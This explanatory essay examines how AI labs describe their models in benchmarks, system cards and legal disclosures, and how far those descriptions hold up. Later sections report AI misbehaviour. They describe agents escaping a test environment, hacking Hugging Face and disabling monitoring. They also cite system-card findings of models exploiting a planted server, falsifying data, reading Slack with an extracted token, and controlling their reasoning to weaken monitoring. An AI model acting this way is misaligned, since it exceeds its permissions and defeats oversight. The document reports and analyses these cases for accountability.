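# How AI labs describe their models and leaders in public, and how far those descriptions can be trusted

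## The documents in which AI labs describe themselves

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also write much of the public record about those models. They publish test results, risk assessments, pages about their executives and, recently, stock-market filings, partly by choice and partly because some laws now require it. A self-description is any public statement by a lab about its own models, staff or governance. Customers, journalists and regulators rely on these statements because outsiders rarely have inside access to the companies.

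Many self-descriptions are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scores 74.2% with tools on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. Fable 5.2 may be 17 points better at hard academic questions, but a reader can't tell what a score means without knowing which model version, questions, harness and effort setting the testers used, how many attempts they counted, and who ran the test and when.

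Even the model's name needs careful reading. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When a safeguard flags a request, a different Claude model often answers in Fable's place, so a "Fable score" can include another model's work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that other models produced about 4% of the output in its test of the previous version, Fable 5.1. How testers treat these cases can change a model's ranking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside tests of the earlier Fable 5, reports that the model's standing dropped significantly where testers scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

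HLE has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, designed to be hard even for specialists. Artificial Analysis now uses a refined version, HLE-Diamond, so its results and those on Anthropic's page come from different exams with nearly the same name. Benchmark names are often ambiguous in this way. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines the sentence "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". The figure is accuracy on the advanced-math portion of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

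A model's training data may also contain the test's questions or answers. This is called contamination, and it can mean that a score reflects memory rather than reasoning. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33%, without tools, on 49 mathematics problems that the benchmark's makers had drawn from papers posted that June. The company added that its training data might overlap with that month, that it had not checked, and that it could not rule out some contamination. A model with web search can also look up answers during the test. For HLE, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam and has another Claude model read the transcripts. It marks an answer wrong if the model retrieved it from such a source.

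The harness is the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools and limits. In Anthropic's September tests, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% on HLE from reasoning alone and 65.0% "with tools", meaning that it could also search the web and run code. Other benchmarks are far more sensitive to the harness. On OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins, Anthropic measured 67.1% for Mythos 5 when the model received the documents as extracted text. Databricks, the company behind the benchmark, had Fable 5 read them as images and got 57.9%. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, so most of that gap probably comes from the test set-up, though Anthropic also ran Mythos 5 without Fable's safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, found that switching the harness alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by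 up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The effort setting determines how much computation a model may use to answer. Claude models offer several levels, from low to max, and Anthropic's product page gives each model's result at the highest level available unless otherwise noted. A customer who pays for medium effort will usually get weaker performance than the page reports. There are exceptions, such as the coding benchmark FrontierCode, on which Fable 5.1 did best at medium. At higher settings it sometimes made small unrequested edits to other files, and any such edit counts as a failure under the benchmark's rules.

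Scores also depend partly on chance. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so Anthropic's standard practice in September was to average five trials. Averaging doesn't remove all the noise. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks from scientific research, the company ran Fable 5.1 ten times on each task and still reported standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models it compared. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because on two-thirds of them a given model succeeds either nearly every time or hardly ever. More runs on the same 70 tasks would not help much, and a three-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

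Who ran the test matters. A self-reported score is measured and published by the model's developer, while an independent score comes from an organisation that did not build the model. For Fable 5 on HLE, Anthropic reported 57.8% without tools and 63.8% with them. Artificial Analysis got 53%, in a test where the model refused 9% of the questions. The scores can differ without either party having made a mistake. The date matters too, because published scores can change. Fable 5.1's score with tools was 65.0% in the September card but 65.6% on the product page by late November, and the notes under the table don't explain the change. A single table can also combine results from several testers, as in the September card, where the rival models' figures come from their developers' own publications or from public leaderboards.

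Readers seldom get all of this information. Reuel and colleagues gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. How much a reader can find out depends heavily on the kind of document in which the result appears.

### The kinds of document

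A launch post is the web page on which a lab announces a model and highlights selected results. The lab writes it and needs no outside approval. Anthropic's post of 9 November 2026 opens with achievements from prerelease testing: the models settled two open questions about black holes, produced working designs for three electronic devices, and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. A launch post is dated and normally stays online, though the lab can edit it. Product pages are less stable. The one with the 74.2% score is undated, and Anthropic can replace its table without keeping the old one visible.

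A system card is the longer document that a lab publishes with a model to report tests of its capabilities and risks; some labs call theirs a model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. Most of it concerns risk, including weapons, hacking and the model's own misbehaviour, and the capability scores come near the end. The lab also writes this document itself, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Outside testers contribute some parts. For the November card on Mythos 5.2, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) assessed how far the model could automate AI research, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. This was a real but limited check, because METR had access to the model but only some information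 from Anthropic. For a broader view, METR refers readers to its own later assessment, which draws on much more internal information.

Old versions of a system card can be fairly easy to trace. The June card begins with a dated changelog, and Anthropic kept an earlier file, whose changelog stops at 11 June, available at a separate address. Commentators also preserve some of the text. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews these cards at length, section by section, most recently in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

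Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in 2019 as a standard record to accompany a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mitchell's group later moved to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which turned the card into a text file stored with each model. By January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models there had a card of some kind, while frontier labs were publishing book-length system cards.

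Company and leadership pages name the people in charge and often describe the firm's structure and purpose. The company writes these pages, and nobody outside it routinely checks them. They tend to be undated, and the company overwrites them when something changes, so old versions survive mainly in web archives.

An appointment notice announces that someone has joined the company or taken a new post. The company writes this too, although journalists can ask the person named. Notices are dated and usually stay online, so they are good evidence of when someone started a job. They are poor evidence that the person still holds it, because a company doesn't have to announce that someone has left.

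A company submits securities filings to a financial regulator when it offers shares to the public, and regularly afterwards. Executives and lawyers write them, and outside auditors examine the financial statements. In the United States, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission may question a filing but do not vouch for its accuracy. Investors can sue over material misstatements, which is a stronger check. Public filings and their amendments stay in the Commission's online database, so readers can compare versions.

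A third-party profile is a description of a lab or model that someone else has compiled, such as an encyclopedia article, an organisation chart or an entry in a model database. Compilers differ in how well they check their information and in whether they show old versions. Wikipedia keeps every revision of an article, while a database may display only the current entry. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* is a careful example. Its heading gives the effort setting and the treatment of flagged requests, and the page includes details that launch posts seldom do, such as an average of 44 minutes per task. Third parties can still have ties to the labs they describe. Artificial Analysis disclosed that it had helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5.1 before the release.

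### False, selective or out of date

A description can fail in three ways, and each calls for a different check.

Anthropic got two details of its testing wrong in the June card. It described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet include it. It also said Fable 5 did best on another benchmark at the "max" effort level, when the right level was "high". Anthropic found and corrected both errors within about two weeks, and they look like ordinary slips. An outsider would have had trouble catching either one, because showing that a statement of this kind is false requires repeating the test or seeing the records.

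Selective descriptions are harder to object to, because every sentence in them may be true. The two solved problems in black-hole physics that the launch post describes are impressive, but a list of successes doesn't show how many comparable problems the models tried and failed to solve. Tables can also omit results. The HLE row on Anthropic's product page has a dash instead of a score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so readers can't tell from it whether Fable 5.2 does better. But the table doesn't leave out every unfavorable result, since it shows the Google model ahead on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Readers can look for what is missing first in the system card and then in other people's tests.

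A description can also be right when written and wrong by the time someone reads it. When Anthropic published the June card, it described safeguards against the use of Fable 5 to develop frontier AI models. Within two days, it changed how those safeguards worked and rewrote the passage. The original wording still appears in commentary, such as Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Scores can become outdated too. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a 66 on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, and called it the highest it had measured. The newer Fable 5.2 has a 65, but Artificial Analysis changed the index between the two scores, so the lower number doesn't show that the model got worse.

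Sometimes two of these failures occur together. The June card's executive summary first gave the risk from misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that the model's developers did not intend, as "low", but the detailed assessment later in the card gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. An outside archive still holds the uncorrected version, so a writer who quotes its summary will misstate Anthropic's assessment even if the quotation is exact.

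## Why labs publish these descriptions and keep revising them

Writing a system card of several hundred pages takes a lot of staff time, and the lab's competitors and critics read it closely. The largest labs now have to publish some of this material by law. Launch posts and most benchmark scores are still voluntary, and labs publish them because they expect to benefit.

### What labs gain by publishing

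The most obvious benefit to labs is attracting customers. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI-assisted coding, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's benchmark data showed the model well ahead of earlier models from OpenAI and competitors such as Anthropic. People choosing a coding tool want that kind of comparison, and a lab has good reason to publish it when its model comes out ahead. Some customers later say they relied on what a lab told them. The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a Californian alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice, and that this led to the use of defective confidentiality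 agreements.

Recruiting is a harder motive to document, because companies seldom explain why they publish things. But in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, to help with recruitment, though the organisation would not always need to share its science. OpenAI released the email in 2024, during its dispute with Musk. Sutskever was writing about research rather than system cards, and OpenAI was then a small nonprofit, so the email shows that the motive existed but not how strong it is now.

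Labs also describe their models and plans to raise money. In 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a pitch document in which Anthropic told investors that it planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Anthropic also argued that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch. That pitch was private, but a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe itself publicly, as Anthropic does in its prospectus.

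Publishing can also shape policy, whether or not labs intend it to. California's legislature based its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, partly on documents that labs already produced. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

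Published reports are also useful to a lab in a dispute with the government. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that a company spokesperson responded by pointing to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

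Labs also say they publish to inform people about risk, but this motive is hard to distinguish from the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale. That is a useful warning to anyone who defends a computer network, but buyers also learn from it that the model is unusually good with code.

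Disclosures that make a lab look bad are better evidence. In early October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which is hard to see as advertising. But days earlier, on 30 September, California's attorney general had announced that the state had served the company with a subpoena (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), so informing the public may not have been OpenAI's only reason for the report.

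### What the law requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Whenever a frontier developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report on its website, no later than the release itself. The basic contents are undemanding:

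- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

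A lab can meet these requirements by including the listed information in its system card instead of writing a separate report, which helps explain why system cards now mix legally required statements with voluntary ones. The list doesn't include general capability scores, so a lab could leave out every result on mathematics, coding and academic questions and still comply, unless its own framework used one of them to assess catastrophic risk. Labs may also redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

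The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban covers statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest mistake in a system card would therefore probably not break the law if the lab had a sensible basis for what it wrote.

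The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, and for the smallest of them $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a single fine is unlikely to deter any of them. A court ruling that a lab had misled the public about catastrophic risk would probably hurt the lab more than the fine.

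The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to an early dispute over these rules. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently over long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said a statement in the model's system card was meant to clarify it. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. That month, Nolan reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

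The disagreement matters beyond this one model because if a lab can use a system card to settle what its framework meant, it can decide what its promise means once the promise becomes inconvenient. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. But a company that calls its new wording a clarification will presumably deny that it changed the framework.

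Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to check. They think California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One writer and one adviser on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its duties were not yet binding in early December 2026. Lawmakers rewrote it in early 2026 to follow California's law closely. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains release duties, a system-card clause and a ban on misleading statements that are nearly identical to California's.

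New York's RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in a few ways. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A large developer must also file a statement of who owns it, and if it is privately held, the statement must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than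 detailed rules can.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most providers must keep technical documentation, hand it to regulators on request, and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

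The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* contrasts California, where labs disclose to the public, with the EU, where they disclose to regulators. That is broadly right for test results, although the EU also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to send regulators a report on each systemic-risk model, and to publish a shortened version only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk. European regulators may therefore have a good deal of information about a model that isn't in its system card.

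The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far higher than California's. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

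### Liability for false claims

A lab that inflated its model's score on an academic exam would probably not violate SB 53, because the score has little to do with catastrophic risk, but more general laws would apply.

Under US consumer-protection law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule nationally, doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. Vague praise, such as "our smartest model yet", rarely leads to liability, but citing a number is riskier.

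Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, close to chance, and that the company had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing. In August 2025 the agency finalised an order barring Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. Workado had agreed to the order, so no court ruled on the facts, and the company paid no fine. Workado was a small firm with a simple product, but a frontier lab could make the same kind of error by measuring a model on one kind of task and advertising the result as if it held for all of them.

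Securities law bars a company from making a false statement of material fact in connection with the sale of its shares, or from leaving out a fact when the omission makes its other statements misleading. Investors who sue over ordinary public statements generally have to show that the company knew they were false or was reckless about it. The company can be liable without any such proof for false statements in the document that registers a public offering. A lab therefore takes on more legal risk when it repeats a benchmark score in its prospectus than it did when it published the score in a launch post. Saying nothing is often safer, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence, which doesn't turn any other statement into a half-truth, can't support a claim under the main anti-fraud rule.

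Several pending cases may settle how these general laws apply to frontier labs. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued in June under several laws, including its deceptive-practices act, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), joined by three other advocacy groups, is a wider civil suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies.

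California's own suit over the Hugging Face attack is the most relevant to how labs describe themselves. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

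### Whether silence is bad news

Labs might disclose a lot even without these laws. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that nearly every seller will voluntarily reveal its quality if sellers can stay silent but can't lie, disclosure is free, and buyers know each seller has the information.

Suppose four labs have run the same test, and their models scored 80, 70, 30 and 20. Buyers know the four scores but not which lab got which, and they will pay $1 million for each point they expect a model to have. If every lab stays silent, buyers expect the average of 50 and offer each lab $50 million.

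The lab with a score of 80 gains by publishing, because it then gets $80 million. Buyers now know that the silent labs average 40, so the lab with 70 publishes too. The two labs still silent have scores of 30 and 20, which average 25, so the lab with 30 gains $5 million by publishing. The last lab gains nothing by publishing, because buyers can already work out that its score is 20. Buyers therefore learn all four scores, even though no lab was required to publish.

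Now suppose publishing costs $15 million. The two best labs still publish, since they keep $65 million and $55 million. The lab with 30 would keep only $15 million, less than the $25 million it gets by staying silent alongside the lab with 20. Those two labs therefore stay silent, and buyers can no longer tell them apart.

The $15 million is invented, but real disclosure does have drawbacks. Testing takes staff and computing power, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses can help rivals, attackers or plaintiffs. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used OpenAI's own report about disabled monitoring in the case against the company, along with a later research paper in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other labs have probably noticed that what they publish could be used against them too.

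The argument also fails if buyers can't tell whether a result exists. Suppose there are now eight labs, two at each score, only one lab in each pair has run the test, and publishing is free again. The tested labs with 80 and 70 publish, and the other six stay silent. Four of those six have no result, and their true scores average 50. The other two have results of 30 and 20. Buyers can't tell the six apart, so they value each at the group's average of about 42, and a lab that knows it scored 30 gets about $42 million by staying silent.

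This second failure seems to me the more serious one for benchmark scores.

A lab can run twenty benchmarks and publish the results of eight, and readers can't know about the other twelve. The dash beside Gemini 4 Carbon in Anthropic's table of exam scores could mean that nobody had run a comparable test, or that a score existed and Google had not published it. Even published scores may not meet the argument's assumption that buyers can take a disclosed fact at face value. Reuel and colleagues found at least one basic setting missing from almost all the published results they examined.

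Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and people are not very good at it. In a laboratory experiment that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, some participants could truthfully reveal a number or withhold it, and others had to guess the withheld numbers. On average they guessed too high, so participants with low numbers could gain by withholding them, and many did.

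Disclosure laws can fix part of this. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, so readers would notice if a system card left them out. But each developer chooses those assessments through its own framework, and it can still say nothing outside the required summaries. The law's ban on misleading statements may even encourage this silence. One commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that a company's safest course is probably not to talk about catastrophic risk at all in interviews or posts. There is little evidence yet on whether labs have started saying less.

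### Claims that are costly to fake

Any lab can write that its model is the best in the world at coding, whether or not it's true, so the claim tells a reader almost nothing. An expensive launch event also tells a reader little, because it costs the same either way. A claim is informative when it would be harder or more damaging for the lab to make if it were false.

A lab that releases a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, lets anyone with enough computing power run the model and repeat the lab's tests. If the lab has exaggerated, outsiders will find out, probably within days. However, the weights don't show whether the test questions were in the training data. Keeping weights private is only weak evidence of exaggeration, because a lab may have other reasons to do so, such as protecting its product or stopping people from removing the model's safeguards.

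Giving outsiders access is a less drastic option. This is most useful when the outsiders choose the tests and can publish a bad result without the lab's permission. METR's assessment for the Mythos 5.2 card only partly met this standard, because Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR had the final say. SB 53 requires a large developer to report how far outside evaluators were involved, but not to involve any. California has since gone a little further with new laws that set standards for independent audits of AI, which the governor's office describes as the first in the country (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). Common standards could make it harder for a lab to present a friendly review as an audit.

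Information that a government compels a company to hand over should be the hardest to fake, but the company may resist. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, the state received mostly OpenAI's descriptions of itself instead of the internal evidence it had requested.

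### What triggers an update

Labs most often publish or revise these descriptions when they release a new version of a model. The release usually comes with a launch post and new scores, and SB 53 requires a new transparency report if the changes are substantial. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial, so two labs could make similar changes and only one publish a report.

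A rival's launch can make a description out of date even if the model it describes hasn't changed. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex outperformed competing models applied to the models available in February 2026. When a new competitor appears, the lab can add it to the comparison table, drop the comparison, or leave it as it was. The lab has an incentive to update quickly when the new comparison is flattering and slowly when it isn't.

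Corrections depend on someone finding the error. Anthropic fixed its June system card within about two weeks, and OpenAI has revised published results for GPT-6 Astra. SB 53 sets no deadline for correcting a system card, but a lab that knowingly leaves up a false statement about catastrophic risk will find it harder to argue that it acted in good faith.

Labs make some updates on a schedule set by law. California and New York both require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so regulators may have information about a lab that is months newer than what the public has.

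Staff changes are the least regulated. SB 53 does not require a lab to name its executives or announce when one leaves. New York's ownership statement must name three contact people, and the developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed, but not their contacts' details. A lab might therefore report a departure to the regulator while its leadership page still shows the old name.

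## What labs disclose about their models and what they leave out

The law lets labs decide much of what they publish about their models, so the contents of a system card depend largely on the lab that writes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, contains dozens of test results, some of them unflattering, but almost nothing about how OpenAI built the model.

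### One system card, part by part

OpenAI revised the card on three dates in September and listed the changes in a log at the top. On 22 September it replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of health advice, because it had configured the earlier runs wrongly. The tables now show only the new scores, so a reader can't tell from them whether the mistake had raised or lowered the old ones.

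The section on data and training has three short paragraphs. In the first, OpenAI says it trained Astra on diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. In the second, it describes in general terms how its models learn to reason. In the third, it warns that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the ones it published at launch. OpenAI names no data source and gives no figure for the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power it used, so the section gives readers nothing they can check.

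OpenAI also reports tests of how the model handles harmful requests. It drew many of these from real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Outsiders don't have the conversations, so they can't check the results. HealthBench is much more open. The test is public, so anyone with access to the model can run it. OpenAI also gives its formula for penalising long answers, so readers can check the adjusted score. The professional version deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra scored 68.2 before the adjustment, with an average answer of 3,185 characters. The extra 1,185 characters lower the score by about 3.5 points, to the published 64.7.

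The alignment section covers whether the model stays within the limits its developers and users set. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a server outside the task that offered a way to cheat. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4% of cases, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't prove Astra would respect every boundary, and another result in the card supports that caution. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to have been left accessible by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so nobody knows how far this behaviour would carry over to real systems.

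Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo doesn't treat low rates like this as substantial evidence, because it had only three days with Astra and because, at the highest effort setting, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in about half the samples. The card includes that warning with the result, which makes the result harder to misuse.

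OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. Readers can check that percentage but not the counts behind it, because the tasks are private and OpenAI's own monitoring system decided what to flag. The card includes four of Astra's flagged cases, which at least show what OpenAI means by "serious". In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

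One of the least flattering findings is that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI reads this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, which works less well if a model can control what it writes there. In traces of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute also found a large increase in its own tests, from 48% to 93%. OpenAI promises not to accept further decline in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit", unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that they are well aligned. It doesn't give the limit, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept the promise.

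The biology section has the most complete numbers. OpenAI's risk policy rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and four tests inform that rating.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
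| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra's unadjusted scores pass two of the four thresholds. OpenAI counts three after adjusting for refusals, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still know the answer. This is the cautious choice, and the card gives both sets of figures. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, tested a prerelease version and reported a score of 57.8% that excludes the questions the model refused. Astra therefore has three different scores on the virology exam, partly because refusals were counted differently.

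OpenAI and a partner wrote the tacit-knowledge questions and never published them. This keeps the questions out of training data, but outsiders can't judge whether they are good. Many tests in the card involve the same trade-off.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its policy. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The card gives the same score but warns that contamination may have inflated it. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended flaw, so it broke in using a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor. This second result is better evidence of Astra's ability, though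 the new version is internal to OpenAI.

OpenAI's staff also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without expert help. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the staff later found that the build it attacked lacked some normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI withholds the products' names and the methods in case the flaws remain unpatched. It reported the flaws to the products' makers, so they can check the claim, but other readers can't. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests of Astra. Both findings could be right, since OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents and the targets may have differed, but readers can't tell without knowing what the targets were.

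The card's section on safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report. Four private organisations, which the card doesn't name, looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety measures) and found none severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, and the company says it has added protections against them.

### What a good report on biological tests would contain

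McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria, and a report can earn full, half or no credit on each. They fall into six groups:

- what threat the test concerns, which scores would suggest that the model is or isn't dangerous, and an example question
- how many questions there are, who wrote them and how the testers graded the answers
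- which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, and how the testers tried to get its best performance
- average or maximum scores, the uncertainty in them and the number of runs
- how human experts did on the same test, or why a comparison with people wouldn't make sense
- how the lab reached its overall conclusion, what result would have changed it, how long the lab had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed

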